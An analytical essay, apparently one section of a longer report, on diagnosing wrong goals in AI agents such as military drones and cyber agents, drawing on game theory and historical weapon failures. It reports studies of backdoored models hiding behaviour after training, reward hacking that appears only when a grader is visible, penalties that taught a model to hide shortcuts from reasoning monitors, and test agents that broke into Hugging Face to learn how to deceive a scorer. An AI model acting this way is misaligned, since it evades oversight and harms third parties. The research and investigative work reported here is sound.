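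Concentrated retraining can leave an agent weaker in other situations. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a version that developers trained for months on small boards, using many positions that the main networks had badly misjudged. It became one of the strongest versions at those sizes, but the page warns users not to expect it to be any good on other sizes. An air force that retrained its drones only on the latest decoys would need to check that they could still handle ordinary radars.

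### Repairs that hide the fault

Retraining can also make a fault harder to see. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) describes an early demonstration at Anthropic, in which researchers trained models to misbehave in response to hidden triggers, then tried to remove the misbehaviour with standard safety training. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), none of the methods worked, and one of them, adversarial training, taught the models to conceal the behaviour better.

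Starace and colleagues argue that faults nobody planted would be even harder to remove, because developers would not know what to look for. That is a reasonable argument about finding the fault. But a behaviour that researchers deliberately tied to a trigger might be more persistent than one a model picked up by accident, so the experiment can't show how well retraining would work on a naturally learned goal.

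Later work came closer to that case. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst training tasks they could find, which taught it to cheat. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. A developer who used only tests without hacking or grading would have seen nothing wrong.

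*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports the effect of penalising a visible symptom. In a small Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run did not contribute to any released model.

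Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had stopped it from mentioning them.

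If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 89 of them would have appeared in the model's written reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, while the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would therefore show a slight drop in shortcuts even though they had become more common.

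Such a penalty could spoil some of investigators' best evidence about a cyber agent built on a language model. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. Similarly, if the developers of the corridor drones penalised only the departures that a tracking radar recorded, the drones might learn to stay in the corridor only where the radar could detect them.

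### What repeated attack did achieve

*Beyond the Board* reports that attackers needed more computing power to find new weaknesses in the defended versions of KataGo than in the original. The repairs helped most when KataGo searched deeply. The original ring attack won 72% of games at ten million visits, whereas the last attacker in the nine-round series won only 42% at 65,536 visits, even though training it took 26% as much computing power as training the defended program. The new attacker that won 81% at 512 visits also became less effective as KataGo searched more.

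With less search, the repairs achieved little. At 256 visits, the new attacker won more than 60% of its games after 500 days of computing on one V100 chip, which was less computing than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the unrepaired KataGo. This result is discouraging for drones, which have small onboard computers and may have only seconds to decide. A cyber agent in a data centre could search for longer.

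Results for language models are more encouraging. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a model alongside an attacker that was also learning. Four attack methods succeeded about 45% to 62% of the time against the original model and about 7% to 25% of the time against the retrained one. The methods could adapt to the retrained model, so this was a harder test than replaying old attacks.

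The latest commercial models also cheat less than some of their rivals. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in 25 scenarios run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. These rates measure what the models did, not only what they wrote, so they are better evidence than a fall in suspicious reasoning. However, they don't show which training methods made the difference.

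An air force may be able to prevent losses just by making a weakness more expensive to exploit. In the earlier example, a decoy cost the enemy 0.05 and gave him a payoff of 0.75 after its cost, compared with 0.5 for jamming. Suppose the air force retrains its drones to ignore cheap transmitters, and an imitation good enough to fool them costs 0.35. The decoy's payoff falls to 0.45, so the enemy switches to jamming.

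The drones would still lose just as much to a decoy if anyone used one, because their goal has not changed. By making decoys unattractive to the enemy, the air force would also have lost its best chance of discovering that the wrong goal was still there, because the enemy would no longer have a reason to trigger it.

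## Whether an enemy shows what it has found

An enemy who discovers that an agent has learned a wrong goal will not report it to the agent's owner, as a hired red team would. If he exploits the flaw at once, the owner will at least see the losses, but if he saves it for a decisive battle, the owner may notice nothing unusual until then.

### When to use a secret weakness

In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a simple model of this choice. The attacker knows of a hidden weakness in a target's computers, and knows that using it now may lead the target to repair it. They compare the attacker to a spymaster who wants to save a double agent for an important occasion but risks the other side discovering the agent first. A wrong goal fits the model well because it is also a hidden weakness that the owner would try to repair if he knew of it.

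The model has four main quantities.

- *Stealth*, S, is the chance that the weakness will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if he holds it back.
- The *stakes*, s, are what he would gain by using it now. He knows today's stakes and how often larger ones occur, but not when they will next occur.
- The *threshold*, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which he will use it.

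The value of the weakness to the attacker, V, depends on the threshold he chooses:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) · w · (P − S)]

Here Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and G(T) is the average gain when they do. The discount factor w makes later gains worth less than immediate ones. The best threshold maximizes V.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die that sets the stakes each year from 1 to 6. They set w at 0.9 and assume stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is 0.1, the attacker does best to use the weakness whatever the roll. If persistence is 1, he should wait for a 4 or higher, which makes the weakness worth 7.69, compared with 6.36 if he uses it every year.

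A simple rule follows from the same assumptions. Using the weakness now brings s plus a future value of wSV, while holding it back brings a future value of wPV. The attacker should therefore use it when

s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the future value the enemy expects to lose by using the weakness. He saves the weakness for later when this loss is large, which happens when persistence is high, stealth is low and the prospect of much larger stakes makes V high.

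### A wrong goal in the corridor drones

Suppose an enemy's research office has learned that the corridor drones chase any emitter. In this invented example, each month has a 0.7 chance of being quiet, a 0.25 chance of an offensive and a 0.05 chance of a decisive battle. By exploiting the flaw, the enemy could shoot down two extra aircraft in a quiet month, six in an offensive and 40 in a decisive battle. The monthly discount factor is 0.98. The flaw has a 0.95 chance of surviving each month if the enemy leaves it alone that month, but only a 0.3 chance if the enemy uses it.

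If he waits for a decisive battle, the numerator is 0.05 × 40 = 2. The denominator is (1 − 0.98 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.98 × 0.65), or about 0.101. The flaw is worth about 19.8 aircraft to him. The table compares this policy with two less patient ones and shows what happens if persistence falls or stealth rises.

| When the enemy uses the flaw | P = 0.95, S = 0.3 | P = 0.5, S = 0.3 | P = 0.95, S = 0.92 |
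|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 6.9 | 6.9 | 49.8 |
| In offensives and decisive battles | 13.5 | 6.2 | 45.0 |
| Only in decisive battles | 19.8 | 3.8 | 28.4 |

With the original figures, the enemy should wait for a decisive battle, because the rule's threshold of about 12.6 aircraft is more than an offensive offers but less than a decisive battle does. There is only about a 51% chance that a decisive battle comes before the flaw disappears for some other reason, such as a software update. If the flaw disappears first, the air force may never learn that its drones had it.

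The middle column describes an air force that retrains its drones often. The enemy then does best to exploit the flaw every month, because retraining may remove it by the next. His decision depends on what he expects retraining to do, so frequent updates could lead him to reveal a wrong goal even if they do nothing to correct it. In Ukraine, where both sides adapt within weeks or months, an enemy who saved a flaw for a decisive battle would often lose the chance to use it.

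In the last column, stealth is high because investigators blame jamming for the losses and leave the drones unchanged. The enemy again exploits the flaw every month, so the air force has plenty of evidence but misreads it. If investigators diagnosed the losses better, stealth would fall and the enemy might start saving the flaw, so there could then be fewer incidents to diagnose. The air force would still benefit, because the flaw would be worth 19.8 aircraft to the enemy instead of 49.8.

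A real attacker has to guess these probabilities. Axelrod and Iliev give figures for ordinary software, all more than a decade old. Attacks that used previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average. Over three years, other people independently rediscovered about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two web browsers. Nobody has comparable figures for wrong goals.

None of the four case studies is a clear example of an attacker who waited for higher stakes. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four unknown software flaws, so it probably had low persistence. Its designers gave it good stealth by having it speed up the centrifuges in short bursts and hide the change from the control panel, and it escaped detection for 17 months. Under the model, early use is best in such a case, and the attackers seem to have used the worm as soon as they could.

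### A secret that Britain used for years

Allied codebreaking in the Second World War shows that an army can exploit an opponent's hidden weakness for a long time without the opponent repairing it. Ultra was the codename for the intelligence that codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England got from reading the more important enemy cyphers. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) describes what they learned and how Allied commanders used it.

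At the end of June 1941 Bletchley broke an Italian cypher that carried messages about supply ships crossing the Mediterranean. British forces used the messages to find the ships, and the share they sank rose from 20% to 50% around the time of their desert offensive that November. Germany responded by strengthening its air power in the Mediterranean and sending 21 submarines there, a third of its operational fleet. These measures neutralised the British base at Malta, which cancelled out the value of the messages for a time. But the Italians kept using the cypher, and Bletchley read 4,000 messages in July 1942, up from 600 a year earlier.

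The German response reduced the losses without removing their cause, much as an air force might reduce its losses to a decoy by escorting the corridor drones. The losses also had an ordinary explanation, because warships and aircraft often find supply ships without reading enemy messages.

In the Atlantic, the British used decrypted messages to steer convoys around German submarines. The submarines sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year. A submarine crew that finds empty sea has even less reason to suspect a broken cypher than a navy that has lost a ship.

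In the model's terms, Britain used its secret constantly because stealth was high. It protected the secret by restricting who handled it, and letting staff in Cairo decrypt one important German key was a rare exception to the wartime rules. The popular story that Churchill left Coventry to be bombed in 1940 to protect Ultra is poor evidence that leaders will hold back from using a secret to preserve it, because Hinsley found no substance in claims that Ultra was of any value during the Blitz.

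Ultra stayed secret until the 1970s, and official reports and memoirs before then described events it had shaped without mentioning it. Allied access to German messages was less secure. When German submarines returned to the North Atlantic in the autumn of 1942, they used a new key that codebreakers at Bletchley couldn't read until December, and Allied losses on the convoy routes rose sharply in the meantime.

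An enemy who exploits a wrong goal could deliberately make the exploitation harder to detect. He could switch on a jammer whenever he switched on the transmitter that lures the drones away, so that investigators would find real jamming at the right time and place. He could also lure away only one flight in five. *Spies in a barrel* (2025) presents a formal model of a similar problem in counterintelligence, in which a state learns about foreign agents from their earlier choices and the agents can hold back to hide what they are doing.

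### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

An enemy can also learn about a weapon by taking it apart. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone called a Molniya flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. Its operators had chosen the station, but onboard software chose the exact point to hit. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed a 19-year-old accounting student and two men aged 41 and 48. These details come from a New York Times investigation, summarised by Tom's Hardware.

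The investigation relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals or had antennas for contact with an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone on a fixed route wouldn't need antennas either, so their absence doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target.

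The best evidence came from the small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The Russians had not encrypted these computers, so investigators could read the terrain pictures the drones used to navigate and the code that specified which kinds of object they had learned to attack. These included propane tanks, and a propane tank was probably the target on 6 July. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the newspaper that developers had trained the system in virtual reality to track particular objects.

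Some details remain uncertain. The reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said it would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed.

Hitting the wall looks like a capability failure, because the drone was apparently heading for the kind of target its developers intended. The code might not reveal a wrong goal either, because its list of object types records only what developers wanted the drone to recognise, and the network may have learned something else. For example, if every propane tank in the virtual training were a white cylinder, the drone might attack any white cylinder. Investigators with an intact computer could check by showing its network new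 pictures, much as the Go attackers could query KataGo. No public account mentions such a test.

The Russian developers knew how they had trained the drone, but it had no antenna and could not send them data about what it did over the city. The wreckage, the computers and the witnesses were all in Ukraine, so Ukraine had better evidence than Russia of what the drone pursued in use.

In response to what they had learned, the defenders put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, which can stop a drone whatever its goal. They also propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. The sheeting makes sense only as a defence against a machine that looks for tanks. There is no public evidence yet of how well the sheeting works.

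Ukrainian officials spoke openly about the threat but said less about their response. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, reported an attack by a Molniya without a control antenna. He later warned that Russia was using the autonomous version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, and said military colleagues would work out what to do "without publicity", according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. Russian attacks had already damaged or destroyed dozens of petrol stations in the region in June. A regional spokesman announced a standard plan to protect them but declined to give engineering details, according to Novyny.LIVE's *У Запоріжжі розробили проєкт захисту АЗС від атак РФ*.

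But seven weeks after the strike, the Russian developers could learn from an American newspaper that Ukraine had read their software and was using sheeting to mislead it.

### Why secrets leak

The model has a single attacker who decides when to use the weakness. In a real army, many units may know about it, and each has its own reasons to use it. A high command might prefer to save the corridor drones' flaw for a decisive battle, but a battery commander who may die tonight cares little about next year. His discount factor w is close to zero, which makes the right-hand side of the rule close to zero too, so he will switch on the transmitter even for a small gain. He gets most of the benefit, but the whole army loses the secret.

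An enemy is also more likely to reveal a flaw when more of its people know about it. If 50 units know and each independently has a 5% chance of revealing it in a given month, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If only three researchers know, with the same individual chance, the figure is about 14%. A trick that soldiers discover at the front is therefore much harder to keep in reserve than one that researchers find in a laboratory.

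Russian forces revealed several of their methods in 2026. Photographs of trucks with zebra stripes soon appeared on social media, and a Russian blogger explained that the paint was meant to confuse Ukraine's Hornet drones (Modern Ghana, *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*). In August, Ukraine destroyed a depot full of generators after Russian state television had filmed it (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine destroys depot that occupiers filled with generators*).

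One leak concerned how a drone chooses targets. Pro-war Russian channels on Telegram discussed disguising fuel tankers as ordinary trucks, and a reader asked whether Hornet drones would then burn every truck. The channel's administrator replied that a Hornet with a low battery and no priority target picks another target arbitrarily, to cause the most damage. Jauns.lv's *"Iznīcinās visas fūres," krievu okupanti, apdraudot civiliedzīvotājus, slēpjas no ukraiņu droniem* reports the exchange. The administrator may have been guessing, but the drone's developers could easily check his theory against their records.

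Using some countermeasures also reveals them to the other side. Russia deployed new jammers against the Starlink satellite links that guide many Ukrainian drones. Ukraine has found about ten of them and destroyed one within hours of detecting it, according to The Insider's *Russian forces hide fuel in milk tankers and jam Starlink*.

Even governments with full control of a secret weapon may use it too soon. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of China's control over exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need. In 2010 China cut them off during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources so that China couldn't repeat the threat. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China would have done better to wait for higher stakes.

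These cases make it likely that many discoveries about a weapon will reach its owner, especially crude ones that soldiers make at the front. They can't show what share of secrets leak, because the secrets that armies kept are missing from the evidence. Most of the leaks also involved things that anyone could photograph or detect, and a cheap transmitter in an empty field is easier to overlook than a striped truck.

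### What a change in enemy behaviour tells the owner

Even if an agent's owner never hears what an enemy has discovered, the owner may be able to infer it from the enemy's behaviour. In August 2023 Russian crews began to lay old tyres on the wings of their bombers. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) reports that The War Zone suggested the crews wanted to confuse missiles that recognise targets by their images, and that an American military technologist supported this explanation a year later.

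Such inferences can help an owner improve a weapon. Developers could retrain drones to recognise Russia's striped trucks, and Newdick points out that they could even teach the drones to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

A change in behaviour is direct evidence only of what the enemy believes. The enemy may be wrong about the drone, or may have another reason for the change. Suppose the air force thinks there is a 10% chance that its corridor drones have a wrong goal that the enemy has discovered. It then finds cheap transmitters in empty fields. It estimates that the enemy would have a 60% chance of setting them out if he had discovered such a goal, and a 15% chance if he had not, because armies use decoys against many weapons. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a discovered wrong goal rises to

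0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 0.31

That isn't proof, but it would justify testing the drones against transmitters of that kind.

If no transmitters appear, the probability falls from 10% to about 5% on the same figures. But this assumes that the enemy uses what he finds. An enemy who is saving the flaw for later would avoid drawing attention to it, so the chance that he sets out transmitters might be only 10%. Their absence would then leave the probability at slightly over 10%, so the air force would learn almost nothing from a year without them.

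Axelrod and Iliev draw the same lesson for computer networks, warning defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting for higher stakes. Axelrod presented an earlier version of the model in *The rational timing of surprise* (1979), where he wrote that leaders may be most overconfident in their ability to predict an opponent when the stakes become large.

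An enemy still can't easily save a flaw for later without leaving a trace. If he plans to rely on it in a decisive battle, he needs to know that it works, and he can usually find out only by trying it on the drones. Each trial, like any other use, risks revealing the secret. The air force might see a transmitter come on for ten minutes on a day with no attack on the corridor, and then never see it again. One drone's unexplained detour could be the only warning before the battle, so it is worth investigating even if no aircraft were lost.

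## Telling a wrong goal from enemy action after the event

An air force investigating a drone's unexplained detour has to infer the drone's goal from what it did. Several goals may explain the same flight, and so may jamming, a decoy or a broken receiver. Investigators learn much more if they can run the drone again under different conditions, but in past inquiries they have often waited a long time to do so or never had the chance.

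### What behaviour can prove

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour by looking for the reward it seems to be maximizing. In a single fixed environment, the problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good, and many less trivial rewards also fit the observed behaviour.

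Watching an agent in varied environments can rule out some of the goals that would explain its behaviour in just one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an observer who chooses an environment, watches the agent act in it and then chooses another. If the observer can freely set how actions lead from one situation to the next, a small number of experiments is enough to learn as much about the reward as behaviour can reveal. Some differences between rewards can't be detected in any environment. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

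The result assumes that the agent maximizes its reward perfectly, which no drone does. Investigators of a combat failure also have to start with an environment that the enemy chose, and the enemy had no reason to choose an informative one.

A good record in training does not rule out a wrong goal in the drones either, if the training was ambiguous between two very different goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if a training method could produce any agent that performs perfectly in such training, it could produce one with the wrong goal.

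Investigators might ask a cyber agent built on a language model why it acted, but the paper's main theorem gives a reason to be cautious about the answer. Developers can reward only the answers they judge to be true, so an agent might learn to give the answer its evaluators would believe instead of its own best estimate. Even perfect feedback in training cannot distinguish the two, because they are the same whenever the evaluators are right. They differ when the evaluators would be mistaken, which is likely during enemy deception. If the investigators already suspect jamming, such an agent might tell them that it was jammed.

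### From one strike to even odds

A calculation with invented figures shows how little a single combat failure proves. Suppose the air force thinks there is a 5% chance that the network shared by all its corridor drones has learned to pursue emitters. A drone then strikes a decoy. The chance of such a strike is 0.6 if the goal is wrong and 0.3 if it is right, because a good imitation can also fool a drone with the right goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a wrong goal becomes

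0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.10

The odds of a wrong goal start at 1 to 19, and each strike doubles them, because a strike is twice as likely under the wrong goal as under the right one. After four strikes the odds are 16 to 19, and the fifth raises them to 32 to 19, making a wrong goal more likely than not.

The five strikes also have to be independent, which they may not be in practice. Suppose the enemy uses five copies of one decoy, and each decoy design draws either every drone or none. After one drone has struck a copy, the other four strikes add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 10%.

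Careless records can destroy even this much evidence. If a clerk enters "enemy action" for every failure near the front, the entry is equally likely whether the agent learned the right goal or a wrong one, so the odds stay at 1 to 19 however many entries there are.

### The replay test

In a *replay test*, engineers run the agent again in a reconstruction of the incident with one fact changed. Here they could give the drone's network the recorded sensor data along with a message that the emitter is a decoy. If the drone still struck it, the strike would have no innocent explanation, because the message would have ruled out the emitter as a threat to the corridor.

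Suppose a drone with the wrong goal would still attack in the replay with probability 0.9, and a drone with the right goal with probability 0.05. An attack in the replay then multiplies the odds that the drone has the wrong goal by 18, compared with 2 for a strike in combat.

| Evidence | Probability of a wrong goal |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One decoy strike | 10% |
| Four independent strikes | 46% |
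| Five independent strikes | 63% |
| One strike, and the drone attacks again in the replay | 65% |
| One strike, and the drone stays at its post in the replay | 1% |
| Any number of entries reading "enemy action" | 5% |

One replay therefore provides slightly more evidence than four further strikes, and it uses up no aircraft. It can also show that the drone had not learned a wrong goal, which no number of decoy strikes could do.

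Researchers already use tests of this kind on language models. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, investigated models that had misbehaved or acted unexpectedly, and found that changing the prompt or the surroundings was by far the best way to check an explanation. In one scenario, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's email asking investors for money. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client used the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model raised this in the email in 65% of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the review with a harmless document.

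They then removed possible motives one at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, while removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it by about ten percentage points each. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it clearly lowered the rate once some of the other motives were gone.

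A test that changes one fact can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same behaviour. Suppose a corridor drone has both a faulty receiver and a wrong goal, either of which would send it to the decoy. If engineers repair the receiver and replay the incident, the drone will fly to the decoy again, and they may wrongly conclude that the receiver had been sound.

The model's own explanations were a poor guide. It endorsed many motives at once, and the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect. In another scenario, DeepSeek R1 deceived its users, apparently to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written into its history. Investigators who had listed only the obvious motives could have missed that one.

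Singh and colleagues also warn that it is hard to know what a change alters. The corridor drones might never have learned what a message about a false emitter means. In that case, even a drone with the right goal would ignore the message and attack, so the figure of 0.05 would be far too low. Engineers would first have to show in another situation that the drones understand such messages.

### A torpedo with three faults

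For a weapon that learns nothing, engineers can run a physical version of the replay test by firing it again with no enemy present. The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo shows the risk of putting this off. It was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, but the Navy had done very little live testing because each one cost so much. Captains soon reported torpedoes that passed under ships, exploded too early or hit without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the weapon, blamed the crews, as Clay Blair recounts in *Silent Victory* (1975), a history of the submarine war against Japan.

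The bureau's explanation was plausible, because a captain under attack can easily misjudge a ship's speed or range. The torpedo also had three faults that made one another harder to detect. It ran about ten feet deeper than its setting. Its magnetic exploder, which was supposed to go off beneath a ship's keel, often went off early or not at all. Its contact exploder tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely.

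In June 1942 submariners in Western Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and measured the depth of the holes. That summer the bureau accepted that the torpedoes ran too deep. After crews corrected the depth, early explosions became more noticeable, and in June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic exploder, which left them dependent on the contact exploder. A month later the submarine *Tinosa* repeatedly hit a disabled Japanese tanker from an almost perfect angle, but nearly all of those torpedoes failed to explode. Its captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor for examination. Engineers then found the jam by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropping dummy warheads from a crane. The Navy had a repair that autumn, nearly two years after the first failures.

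Combat produced failures from the start, and eventually so many that the submariners insisted on an inquiry. That partly supports the view that war exposes flaws. But the faults were identified by the net, cliff and crane tests, each of which ruled out the enemy and the captain's aim as causes. Each repair also revealed the next fault, much as Kimi K2.5's response to the country appeared only after researchers had removed stronger motives.

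### Allied aircraft and the Patriot

In 2003 allied aircraft, not the enemy, exposed serious faults in Patriot, the US Army's air-defence system. Patriot crews had gone to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. But in the first 30 days of fighting there were nine ballistic missile attacks they might have had to counter, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

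In late March, one Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him. About a week later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how the last of these happened. Interference between radars had made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the missile and found the aircraft instead.

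The Army had much of the relevant information years earlier. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, described the dangers of relying on its automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. *Machine Failing* reports that testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training. The system's method of recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly in exercises too, and a Pentagon task force wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" about why this never led to a proper repair.

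*Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Operators try out a system only when it is nearly finished, when changing its basic design costs too much. Hawley puts more weight on the Army's excessive trust in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War. The two explanations are compatible, and neither depends on enemy deception. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the "ready" order. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had followed their training. In 2017 he reported that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software.

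The British inquiry attributed the Tornado's loss to a combination of causes, including how Patriot classified targets, its automatic operation, the rules for firing, and the failure of the signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The battery was also waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States. The time the crew had to decide is uncertain. The inquiry put it at about a minute, but Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it at less than ten seconds.

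The investigators had a great advantage over anyone who might examine the corridor drones, because the victims were allies. Nobody could mistake the shootdowns for successes or attribute them to the Iraqis. If Patriot had made the same error about an Iraqi aircraft, the battery would have recorded a successful defence, and the error might have gone unnoticed.

An enemy attack revealed a Patriot fault in 1991, when a battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Army investigators correctly traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. However, specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction. They had given it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

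Investigators can overlook a machine's role in an accident even when no enemy is involved. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later inquiries found that the touch-screen steering system had made their mistakes more likely. *Machine Failing* points out that investigators can declare software faultless if they check only whether the code met its requirements. A drone with a wrong goal could pass that kind of inquiry because it would be doing what it learned in training.

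### Losses without an agreed cause

In December 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170, a secret reconnaissance drone, over Iran. The NATO-led force said operators had lost control of an unarmed aircraft on a mission over western Afghanistan. A few days later, Iran showed a largely intact drone on television and claimed its electronic warfare unit had brought it down. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the control link and then fed the drone false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

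The American government has never published a full explanation, and Iran kept the aircraft. Iran wanted credit for a capture, while the United States, which had the flight records, had reason to deny that a capture was possible. The intact airframe is consistent with a controlled landing guided by false position data, but it does not rule out a malfunction that left the autopilot working. Both accounts describe a capability failure. If the drone had chosen its own course, investigators would also have had to consider a wrong goal, with no more evidence to go on.

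In Ukraine, a drone recorded as "lost to jamming" may have been jammed by its own side. Friendly fire and friendly jamming are among the main causes of equipment losses at the front, according to Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian drone maker Frontline Robotics, whom UNIAN quotes from a Business Insider report. Soldiers often cannot tell whose drone is overhead, so they shoot at it, jam every radio-controlled drone in the area or, if it trails a cable, cut the cable. One soldier said that everyone in his unit carried scissors to cut the cables. Nobody knows how many Ukrainian drones are lost this way.

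The Russian and Ukrainian armies use some of the same frequencies, so a jammer aimed at one side's drones can also disable the other's. Baker's *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic* gives the example of Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones and Russia's Zala drones. The location of the jamming sometimes hints at which side caused it. Defense Mirror's *Drone Fratricide Witnessed Over Ukraine* reports that Russian sources suspected their own side when they noticed jamming four or five kilometres behind the front, where they thought Ukrainian equipment was unlikely to reach.

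Soldiers may also have reasons to falsify the record. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, citing The Moscow Times, reports that Russian troops have passed off their own downed drones as Ukrainian to collect rewards. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet with an interest in such stories, but the incentive is plausible. An analyst who trusted the soldiers' claims would count downed Russian drones as Ukrainian losses.

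To reduce the confusion, Ukrainian operators sometimes tell neighbouring units when and where a drone will pass, and Delta, the army's online battle-management system, has a layer for tracking Ukrainian drones. Investigators could also use records of this kind to check whether a friendly jammer was on when a drone went astray.

None of these failures is a proven case of a wrong goal. The torpedo did not pursue anything, engineers programmed Patriot and the RQ-170 instead of training them, and people fly most Ukrainian drones. The cases do show that when several causes could explain a failure, investigators tend to begin with the crew or the enemy and examine the machine's design late, if at all.

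### An investigation that could judge motive

A recent inquiry into AI agents got much further because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To investigate, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

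OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. An outsider who saw only the intrusion might reasonably have concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

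METR concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they hardly needed stolen answers. But they did not simply submit those flags, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never included such a check.

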